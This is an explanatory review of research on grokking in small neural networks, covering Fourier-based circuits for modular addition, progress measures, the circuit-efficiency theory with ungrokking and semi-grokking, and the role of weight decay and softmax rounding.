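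The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how to combine cosets. If a number below 66 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 6 and remainder 9 when divided by 11, it must be 20. The team argues that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. The neurons of each frequency favor a set of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the correct answer is strongly favored at every frequency. The team calls this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and describes it as a single abstract algorithm that the Clock and the Pizza implement differently.

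The evidence covers far more networks than the earlier studies did. The team trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using either constant or learned attention in the transformers, and fitted simple waves to the inputs of the first-layer neurons. In most of the settings they tried, replacing the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. After they renumbered the inputs so that every wave had frequency 1, neurons from an MLP, a Clock and a Pizza looked alike. At modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. Later layers of transformers were less uniform, and fitting many of their neurons also required waves in a + b.

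The circuits fit the same description partly because the description is abstract. It leaves open how the weights combine a and b, which is where Zhong and colleagues found that their circuits differed. The description is still informative, because a network that stored its answers in a lookup table would not fit it. The extension to permutations is less secure, since it relies on Stander and colleagues' account, and McCracken and colleagues did not train on the many groups between the two cases.

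### Algorithm, frequencies and neurons

Networks that grok under different training methods also learn the same kind of algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which is the combination of the optimizer and the method for calculating each weight's learning signal. Their main networks were MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on addition modulo 31. With four of the rules, the networks only memorized the training data, but every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier computation.

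None of these networks used the Pizza algorithm. Their distance irrelevance was above 0.97, as one would expect if they formed a torus, since they received the two numbers side by side. With the standard rule, waves in a + b − c explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in Nanda and colleagues' network, but this part of the logits alone was enough to classify every unseen pair correctly.

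The frequencies vary much more. In the examples that Sager and colleagues compared, networks trained in the standard way, by backpropagation with the Adam optimizer, needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies available at modulus 31 to recover 95% of their accuracy. Networks trained with deep feedback control, where a controller pushes the output toward the correct answer during training, needed 9.3. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, but they do not know why.

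Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on S5 in 50 runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, so the researchers concluded that universality holds only in its weak form.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that, for any finite group, training a two-layer network with squaring neurons drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. For modular addition, each neuron ends up with the frequency that was strongest in it at the start, and random starting weights make every frequency equally likely. The proof assumes that the network trains on the complete table, so it does not cover networks that memorize first. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that similar networks learn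 the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

The circuits differ most at the level of neurons. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the circuit used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, measured by the size of their outgoing weights. Weight decay had removed most of the outgoing weights of neurons with a weak learning signal. When the researchers gave every neuron a signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. When they made the same change after grokking, the circuit spread over nearly the whole layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

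The size of the circuit had practical effects:

| | Concentrated circuit (154 neurons) | Distributed circuit (254 neurons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs of further training to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

A new network needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so only the concentrated circuit gave a head start. Much of its advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which were available to learn subtraction. However, the difference in size depends on how weight decay enters the update. With AdamW, the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues used, the standard circuit was already spread over the equivalent of 91% of the layer, and equalizing the signals raised this only to 96%.

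A researcher who has analyzed one of these networks can therefore expect the next one to add with waves, at least if its architecture is similar. But the researcher still has to measure which frequencies each network uses and which neurons carry them.

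## What changes inside the network before test accuracy jumps?

Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies of their main network after training, then looked for the same waves in copies of its weights saved during training. They found that a circuit built on these waves had been forming for thousands of epochs while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor.

### Restricted and excluded loss

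The aim was to find progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly before its behavior changes. The two main ones start from the logits. For any one candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs fill a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. Any such table is a sum of 12,769 waves, most of which vary with both a and b. The measures delete different waves from this sum and then recalculate the loss:

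- Restricted loss is the loss that remains when only the key frequencies are left in the logits. Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term and 20 waves, four for each key frequency: the products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b. These products combine into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing from the logits and everything else is still there.

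Restricted loss measures how well the generalizing circuit would do by itself, and excluded loss measures how well the network would do on its training pairs without that circuit. These losses can separate the two circuits because memorized answers should look irregular across the table, and an irregular table has its content spread over all 12,769 waves. The 20 waves at the key frequencies would then hold only about 0.16% of that content, so deleting them should hardly affect memorization, while deleting all the other waves should destroy it.

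Both measures are needed. A low restricted loss shows that the network contains a working generalizing circuit, but the network's answers may not depend on it, as in the invented network whose lookup neurons outweighed its angle neurons. A high excluded loss shows that the network's answers on training pairs depend on the key frequencies, but those frequencies may not be enough to answer unseen pairs.

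All of this assumes that memorization does not also use the key frequencies. Neel Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that this assumption was not entirely obvious but was probably fine in practice. Nanda and Lieberum's blog post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), which preceded the paper, provides some evidence for it. They calculated a version of restricted loss separately for training pairs and unseen pairs, and the two curves were almost identical. If much of the memorization had used the key frequencies, the training pairs should have had lower loss.

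A more serious drawback is that both measures require knowing the final key frequencies. At epoch 3,000, a researcher would have had to choose among about 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies, without knowing that there would be five. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how unevenly the network's weights were spread across frequencies, which requires knowing only that waves matter. But this unevenness rose sharply only during the jump, so it gave little warning.

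Nanda also told AXRP about a rough attempt to forecast the jump by extrapolating the main trends in the logits. As he remembered it, the method predicted from epoch 8,000 that the network would grok at epoch 11,000, and the network grokked at 10,500. But the method worked only when he calculated the trends from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the training of their main network into three phases.

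| | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Falls quickly | Flat | Stays very low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

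The last row tracks the parameter norm, which is the square root of that sum.

During the memorization phase, the network does not yet use the key frequencies it will later rely on, since deleting them does not hurt its performance. The weights grow substantially, and Nanda and Lieberum saw signs that the MLP does most of the memorizing. Doubling one weight matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged, but the sum of squared weights is smallest when the two matrices have equal norms. Weight decay therefore tends to even out the norms of successive matrices. Memorization left the MLP's matrices larger than the others, and they shrank to match between epochs 1,000 and 3,000.

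During circuit formation, the training and test losses stay flat, but excluded loss climbs. The network's answers on training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies, so the generalizing circuit is already taking over on those pairs. Restricted loss begins to fall, and by epoch 7,000 a few frequencies stand out in the embedding. Because the weights shrink throughout this phase, Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay drives the change by favoring a circuit that solves the task with smaller weights.

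Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when the sum of squared weights falls sharply. By then excluded loss has leveled off. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network learns the generalizing mechanism before the jump, and that the jump comes when weight decay removes what is left of memorization. Restricted loss supports this directly, because it is already falling while the intact network's test loss is still flat, and calculating it amounts to removing the memorization by hand.

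The last two phases overlap. Restricted loss falls further during cleanup, so the generalizing circuit is still improving while memorization disappears. Nanda acknowledged to AXRP that the phases were not perfectly distinct. The earlier post had divided the run into four overlapping stages, with the generalizing circuit developing rapidly between epochs 8,000 and 12,000 and the network losing its memorization between 9,000 and 13,000. Some of the jump in test accuracy therefore probably comes from a stronger generalizing circuit, but it is hard to tell from these curves how much.

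The sum of squared weights also does not show which weights shrank. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast he was not sure whether training shrinks one set of weights while growing another, or converts the memorizing weights into generalizing ones.

### Why a half-built circuit does not show

The memorizing circuit also produces logits for unseen pairs. Training never corrects these logits, so they are more or less haphazard, and they can be large. As Nanda explained on the AXRP podcast, this makes a memorizing network significantly worse on unseen pairs than one that gives every answer the same probability. To spread its probability evenly, the network would have to detect that a pair was unseen, and training doesn't reward that.

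A rough calculation shows how this noise can hide a working circuit. Suppose that the generalizing circuit puts the correct answer a margin m above each of the 112 wrong answers. Suppose also that the memorizing circuit adds random noise to all 113 logits, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The generalizing circuit would get every pair right by itself, but the largest of 112 noise values is typically about 2.5s, which often outweighs the margin. The share of unseen pairs that the whole network gets right depends on the ratio of m to s:

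| m divided by s | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 91% |

If m doubles while s halves, the ratio m/s rises from 1 to 4 and test accuracy rises from 8% to 91%. Training accuracy stays at 100% because the memorizing circuit favors the correct answer on the training pairs.

This does not fully explain why the jump is so abrupt after 8,000 epochs of gradual change. On the AXRP podcast, Nanda offered several guesses but said the paper had not answered the question rigorously. One was that the removal of the memorizing weights is self-reinforcing. As the generalizing circuit improves, the training loss depends less on those weights, and at some point weight decay outweighs whatever was maintaining them. Another was that the parts of the generalizing circuit speed up each other's growth, since each is useful only alongside the others. He also suspected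 that the optimizer, AdamW, contributes to the abruptness, because it averages the updates from the loss over many steps but applies weight decay separately.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In a comment under Nanda and Lieberum's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen the generalizing circuit while it was still too weak to help. Strengthening it requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The network could offset this by shrinking its memorizing weights, but then the training loss should rise, because the new circuit cannot yet replace them.

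Nanda thought the network replaces its memorizing circuit with a generalizing one, which surprised him. His evidence was that excluded loss rises smoothly long before test accuracy jumps. He suspected that the memorizing weights shrink at the same time, but he had not looked closely enough to be confident.

This reply is evidence that the exchange happens, but does not explain why. It happens partly because the two circuits' logits add up, so the new circuit can help before it can solve the task alone. If it raises the correct logit by 0.1 relative to the others, the memorizing circuit can contribute 0.1 less and the training loss stays the same. The same few waves can do this for all the training pairs at once. But Kokotajlo's objection does hold for a small enough circuit. Later work on how the waves form, described below, found that weight decay wipes out waves that start below a certain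 size.

### Other networks

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) followed individual neurons through grokking on a different task, sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network has to learn from the data. The network had one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained on 1,000 examples.

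At each stage of training, the researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce the network's predictions. They removed neurons with the smallest incoming weights first. This method requires no knowledge of the final circuit. The group was large before the jump and shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell. In five runs, the final groups had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

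Until shortly before the jump, these few neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Then their norms grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms decayed, most of them toward zero. After the jump, the small group by itself matched the whole network's predictions on test examples, while the remaining neurons matched them less well than before. This is evidence, at the level of individual neurons, that the generalizing circuit takes over and the memorizing circuit is removed. The network was trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so grokking does not require AdamW.

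Merrill and colleagues can only guess what the small group of neurons computes. Eight neurons are enough to detect each combination of the three relevant numbers separately, and the researchers also found a design that needs only six. Four neurons could also solve the task, but none of their runs produced such a network.

The timing looks different in modular addition, where the generalizing circuit improved for thousands of epochs before the jump. But a neuron's norm does not show which inputs it responds to, so a neuron could improve at the task without its norm growing. Merrill and colleagues note that earlier work on sparse parity found signs of progress before the jump.

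They also argue that the early network does not strictly memorize. When they trained a transformer on modular addition, it got some unseen pairs right before it grokked. Its accuracy at that stage matched the share of test pairs it could have answered from the training data by swapping the two numbers. With division, where the order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He and colleagues report the same effect with swapped pairs in a grokking run at p = 23. Their network first adds the two numbers' weights, so the order of the numbers cannot affect its answers. They trained it on 75% of the pairs, and its parameter norm was still growing when the test loss dropped sharply. Weight decay became the dominant force only from about step 10,000, and it then slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

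The jump therefore does not require a sharp fall in the total size of the weights. Memorization also looked different, with all the frequencies in each neuron growing at different speeds and producing a distorted version of the wave solution that fitted only the training data. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies. This resembles cleanup, except that the removed components were also waves.

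### How training finds the waves

Waves can solve modular addition, and training arrives at them partly because of a competition between frequencies. Any list of random numbers is a mixture of waves, so each neuron starts with a little of every frequency. He et al. showed that in networks with squaring neurons and small starting weights, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others early in training.

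A frequency's growth rate in a neuron depends on its size and on how well the neuron's input and output waves align. If the input phase is φ and the output phase is ψ, the growth rate is proportional to cos(2φ − ψ), so it is highest when the output phase is twice the input phase. Training also rotates the phases toward this relation, which researchers find in trained networks. A frequency that starts out large and well aligned usually dominates the neuron eventually.

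Small differences at the start can decide the outcome because growth accelerates. In the simplest case, the phases line up and the input and output waves have the same size r, which grows at the rate r² in suitable units. If r starts at 0.010 for one frequency and 0.012 for another, it reaches 0.05 and 0.30 respectively by time 80. The second frequency's waves, initially 20% larger, are then six times as large.

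This analysis begins by splitting the weights into waves, so it takes for granted that waves are the right way to describe them. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the training data instead. Suppose a neuron has input weights u for the first number and v for the second, and output weights z for the candidate answers. While all the weights are small, the main update to u for a given a is proportional to the average over b of

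v(b) × z(a + b),

after subtracting the product of the average v and the average z. The product pairs b with a + b because a + b is the correct answer for that input.

If v and z are waves with the same frequency, this average is a wave in a of that frequency. If their frequencies differ, the average is zero, so each frequency reinforces only itself. Other patterns generally lack this property. Adding a to every number shifts a pattern along, and waves are the patterns that change only in phase under every such shift.

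The argument also depends on the neurons' activation function. In modular addition, knowing a alone gives no information about the answer, so the simplest terms in the update cancel out. The remaining terms come from the curvature of the activation function near zero. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks with squaring or ReLU neurons generalized with suitable weight decay. Networks with linear neurons could hardly learn even the training data, and networks with tanh neurons, which have no curvature at zero, generalized poorly.

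Weight decay keeps small waves from growing. In the simple case above, the growth rate becomes r² − λr, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so a wave grows only if it starts larger than λ. With λ = 0.011, the wave that starts at 0.012 grows and the one that starts at 0.010 dies out. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of filtering in a network with 2,000 neurons at p = 113. Most neurons shrank toward zero, and a single frequency dominated in each of the few that grew. Some of the training data was mislabeled, but the correctly labeled examples drove nearly all of the growth in these neurons.

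To test the theory, Wang and colleagues simulated only the main terms of the update and compared the result with a real network that had the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simulation predicted the correct frequency for 93% of those neurons. But the test used p = 7, which allows only three frequencies, so random guesses would have been right about a third of the time.

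Wang and colleagues ran a more impressive test with a different operation, XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. By the same reasoning, a network trained on XOR should develop Hadamard patterns, which consist only of 1s and −1s up to scale, instead of waves. They trained a network on the XOR of numbers from 0 to 63, and its neurons did develop these patterns.

Both theories assume small weights and a network that still gives every answer about the same probability. A network that has memorized its training data no longer fits this description. The theories therefore explain which frequencies become strongest early in training better than how the circuit grows between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

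### The random-walk account

In 2022, Beren Millidge proposed a different explanation of grokking, in which training moves at random among the many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, a network halfway through the long plateau should be no closer to the generalizing circuit than it was at the start.

Nanda and colleagues' measurements contradict this. Excluded loss rises steadily during the plateau, and restricted loss falls before test loss does. They also trained on the full training set at every step, so random sampling of examples could not have driven a random walk.

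Chance could still matter through the random starting weights. Nanda told AXRP that, before training began, a direction in the embedding that ended up representing sin(15a) was already closer to that wave than to any other, although he could not remember exactly how he had measured this. Kokotajlo had asked how a circuit that starts from lucky initial weights differs from one that a random walk finds, and Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart if the walk finds the circuit early, for instance within the first 200 steps.

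## Why does the generalizing circuit win?

Once a network has memorized its training data, training accuracy can't explain why further training replaces the memorizing circuit with the generalizing one. Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay favors the simpler solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory that made new predictions, and tested four of them. They proposed that weight decay favors the generalizing circuit because it can produce the same logits with smaller weights, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

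### Circuit efficiency

The theory treats training as the minimization of a sum of two terms:

total loss = L + α × ½P²

Here L is the cross-entropy loss on the training examples, P is the parameter norm, and α sets the strength of weight decay.

If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1 always lowers L. For example, with 113 possible answers and a correct logit 10 above all the others, the loss is about 0.005, and doubling the logits reduces it to about 0.0000002. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the second term. Training settles where the two effects balance.

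Circuits differ in how much parameter norm they need to produce logits of a given size. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it needs less. Because the logits of two circuits add up, training can shift strength from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, which lowers the norm without changing the logits on the training data. The network's outputs gradually come to depend on the more efficient circuit, while training accuracy stays perfect.

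According to the theory, three ingredients are sufficient for grokking:

1. There is a generalizing circuit that fits the training data, as well as a memorizing one.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly.

### A two-circuit simulation

Varma and colleagues first checked that these ingredients produce grokking in a model simple enough to control completely. Their simulation replaces the neural network with two fixed lookup tables that stand in for the circuits. One table has the right answer for every input, while the other has right answers for the training inputs and confident wrong answers for the rest. The logits are the sum of the two tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength.

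Each strength is the product of two numbers, which gradient descent adjusts separately. The update to each number is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly at first if both numbers start close to zero. For both circuits, the first number started at 0. The second started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit, which made the initial update to the generalizing circuit's first number 200 times smaller. At equal strength, the memorizing circuit had a norm of 2 and the generalizing circuit had a norm of 1.

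The simulation reproduced the usual grokking curves. The memorizing circuit grew first, and the generalizing circuit did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then took over from the memorizing circuit, and the total norm and test loss fell. When the researchers raised the generalizing circuit's norm from 1 to 4, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

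Whether the memorizing circuit disappears completely depends on how fast a circuit's norm grows with its strength. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assumed that a circuit of strength w has a norm proportional to w^(1/κ). The table shows the sum of the two circuits' squared norms, which weight decay penalizes, for three ways of dividing a total strength of 9 between the circuits.

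| Generalizing + memorizing strength | κ = 1.2 (as in the simulation) | κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |
| 8 + 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 + 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |

At κ = 1.2, the division of strength with the lowest weight-decay penalty leaves some in the memorizing circuit, while at κ = 3 it leaves none. Varma and colleagues proved that the boundary lies at κ = 2. Their theory explains why the generalizing circuit takes over, but it implies that the memorizing circuit disappears completely only for some values of κ.

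### Why memorizing gets more expensive

The simulation assumes that the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain why it would be by considering what happens when one example is added to the training data. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right, so it doesn't have to change. A memorizing circuit almost always gets it wrong, so its weights have to change to fit the example, which generally requires a larger weight norm. The norm needed to memorize the data therefore grows with the number of training examples, while the norm needed to compute the rule stays the same.

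Suppose, for illustration, that storing one example takes weights whose squares add up to 1, and that computing the rule takes weights whose squares add up to 900, however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Norm needed to memorize | Norm needed for the rule | Cheaper circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 20 | 30 | Memorizing |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | Generalizing |

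In this example, 900 is the critical dataset size, the number of training examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The network should grok if the dataset is well above this size. If it is well below, the memorizing circuit is more efficient and the network should never generalize, however long it trains. Doubling weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical dataset size should not change.

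Real networks don't have to store examples one by one, so the efficiency of memorizing may not fall this regularly as the training set grows. For some tasks, the rule might not become more efficient than memorizing even with the complete table. That may be why the OpenAI team's networks never generalized on one polynomial, even when trained on nearly the whole table.

### Four tests

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, much like those of Nanda and colleagues. They first measured efficiency in networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They obtained pure memorization by training on random answers, so that there was no rule to learn. For pure generalization, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks in which the waves of the Fourier multiplication algorithm made up more than 95% of the logits'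 norm. They varied the amount of data and the strength of weight decay, then compared networks with similar logits.

As predicted, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when they had more examples to store, while the amount of data made no difference for generalizing networks. But efficiency varied a lot between random starting points, and the best memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Random answers may also exaggerate the norm that memorizing requires. A network that memorizes real sums can store 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 as one fact, but it can't do this when the two pairs have unrelated answers.

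The second and third tests concerned what Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If networks use the rule only because there are many examples, they should return to memorization when examples are taken away. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, although the networks had trained on them earlier. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, the change from high to very low accuracy was sharp, with middling results at sizes in between.

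The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. This is the most impressive result, because one would expect the strength to matter in a process that weight decay is supposed to drive. Many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks the team tried also showed ungrokking, and for most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it trains on new material, except that these networks were trained further on only a subset of their original data. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that grokking is delayed only because a good representation takes a long time to find, since these networks already had one and lost it with further training.

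In the fourth test, Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling accuracy in a network whose two circuits are about equally efficient. Such cases are hard to produce because networks take extremely long to grok near the critical dataset size, that size varies with the random starting weights, and accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between the circuits. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six had clearly semi-grokked by the end, and one run settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

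Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory did not strictly imply it, since training could also have settled on one of the two circuits. Many of the other runs stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its parameter norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the network had formed a second generalizing circuit that was more efficient than the first but slower to learn.

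The two experiments also give different thresholds. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 to reach it. If the critical dataset size depended only on the task, these numbers should have matched. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. Networks starting from grokked weights also ended with lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, so training from scratch did not reach the best available solution.

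Later work has used the critical dataset size in this looser sense. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies networks with about 12,000 parameters and measures how much of the table the training data must cover before a network generalizes. It treats that threshold as the counterpart of the critical dataset size.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the theory is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the OpenAI team's division run. In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry call it a persistent myth that grokking requires explicit regularization. In Dmitry's experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks often learned modular addition immediately without explicit regularization. The optimizer and learning rate mattered more than expected, and higher learning rates favored generalization.

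This disagreement is partly about what "grokking" means. Dmitry uses the word for any sudden improvement on unseen examples, and most of these networks improved before they had fitted even half of their training data. These networks show that generalization is possible without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues do not dispute, but they do not show why a network that has already memorized its data later switches to a generalizing solution.

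Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete. They suggest that another force also favors efficient circuits, perhaps a tendency of gradient descent itself, and that the speed of the change depends on the sum of this force and weight decay. Grokking would then slow as weight decay weakens, but could still happen without any. This fits the observations, but in 2023 it was only a guess.

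Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding in the computer's arithmetic is one reason grokking is so hard to produce without weight decay. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax, the standard function for turning logits into probabilities, divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the correct logit is far enough above the rest, rounding removes the other terms from the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the computed loss is exactly 0, and the part of the update that would raise the correct logit disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

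In networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, test accuracy started to rise if there was enough data, then stopped rising when the collapse set in. The rise lasted longer when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. When the training data covered only 40% of the table, the collapse came before any progress on unseen pairs, so the network looked exactly like one that cannot grok. To check that the missing updates were the cause, the researchers set those updates to zero in other runs, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

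The team then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, and called the result StableMax. With this change, networks grokked without any regularization on the same 40% of the table. Their parameter norm rose substantially as they grokked, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why the logits get so large. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, making every weight 10% larger makes every logit 33% larger and changes none of the answers. After memorization, updates pointed largely in this scaling direction, especially in the output layers. When the researchers removed that component from every update, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. They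 argue that weight decay causes grokking mainly because it pulls the weights back along the same direction.

This changes the role of weight decay but does not refute the efficiency explanation, because a circuit can produce more logit per unit of norm even while the norm is growing. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, in networks of this kind, gradient descent without weight decay gradually increases the gap between the correct logit and the others relative to the parameter norm. This is close to a preference for efficient circuits, and it is one of the tendencies Varma and colleagues had in mind. Softmax collapse would stop this tendency before it had much effect.

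StableMax is not a clean test of this, however, because it changes the loss function as well as the rounding. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rewrote the standard calculation to stay accurate for very large logits and tried it without weight decay on the task a² + b² modulo 97. With the usual calculation, test accuracy reached 61% and then fell to 23% at around step 1,250, when the rounding errors began. With the accurate version, it kept rising, to 85%. So learning can continue without weight decay if the arithmetic is accurate, although here it did not lead to perfect generalization.

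The same rounding errors account for another proposed cause of grokking. Networks trained with the Adam optimizer sometimes show repeated spikes in training loss, called slingshots, which can coincide with jumps in test accuracy. Slingshots were Dmitry's favorite explanation of late generalization. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that the spikes disappear even if only the loss calculation uses 64-bit numbers. Barron and colleagues found that they also disappear with the accurate softmax, and that networks trained with weight decay then grokked faster in all five runs, so slingshots hinder grokking at least in that setting. Varma and colleagues used 64-bit numbers to reduce such errors, so their results are unlikely to come from rounding.

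Barron and colleagues also explain that AdamW does not exactly minimize the total loss that Varma and colleagues wrote down, because it applies weight decay separately from the updates that come from the training loss. Once training settles, though, the effect resembles an ordinary penalty on the squared norm. The penalty's strength is the weight decay setting multiplied by ε, a constant in the optimizer that is usually 0.00000001. The theory should therefore describe where training ends up better than how it gets there.

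### Moving among solutions that fit the data

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the same process without dividing the network into circuits, using the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. In its simplest example, a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly.

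Training started with the weights −1 and 1. The weights quickly moved to about 0 and 2, where the training loss is almost zero but the model doubles the second number. Weight decay then slowly pushed them along the line of solutions with zero training loss to about 1 and 1, the point on the line with the smallest norm. There the model adds any two numbers correctly. This second stage took longer with weaker weight decay.

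Musat proved that in a broad class of networks, once the weights are near the set of perfect solutions, weight decay moves them along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest, while the loss only keeps them close to it. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction best during the jump in test accuracy. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast stage of fitting and a slow stage of norm reduction.

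Both analyses assume very weak weight decay and a loss that can reach zero, such as squared error. Cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound, so the results do not cover the networks of Varma and colleagues and support their theory only by analogy. The results also suggest that a network can pass through a continuous range of solutions, whereas the circuit theory describes a transfer between two.

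Neither analysis explains the networks that grokked while their norm was rising. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026) helps to separate the norm's effect on speed from its effect on the outcome. In ordinary training, the networks grokked when the norm had fallen to a nearly constant value. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level, from 15% below that value to 15% above it. The networks grokked at every level, but the time to grok grew exponentially with the norm. Across the levels tested, this time varied by a factor of about 19 with the norm and only about 2 with the learning rate.

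These runs used weight decay, but it can have had little effect of its own because it shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, which the rescaling undoes. The cross-entropy loss alone must therefore have led to the generalizing solution. A natural explanation is that, when the total norm is fixed, the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so a lower training loss. The effect changed in networks with layer normalization because it rescales activations inside the network, so the size of the weights no longer determines the size of the outputs.

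Weight norm alone is not enough to predict when a network will generalize. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers selected a small subset of a network's connections after it had grokked, reset them to their initial values, and trained them alone. This subnetwork generalized much faster than complete networks whose initial weights had been scaled to the same norm, so having the right connections mattered more than having small weights.

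How one measures the size of the weights also matters. The usual norm adds up their squares, but a penalty could instead add up their absolute values, which favors solutions where most weights are zero. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, studied the choice of penalty in linear regression, a much simpler setting. They proved that the late improvement on new data is larger for penalties that favor sparse solutions, and when the true rule depends on few inputs. They also constructed a family of norms for which every solution fits the training data, while the error on new data jumps from zero to that of a model that always outputs zero. The smallest solution therefore generalizes only if the penalty suits the task.

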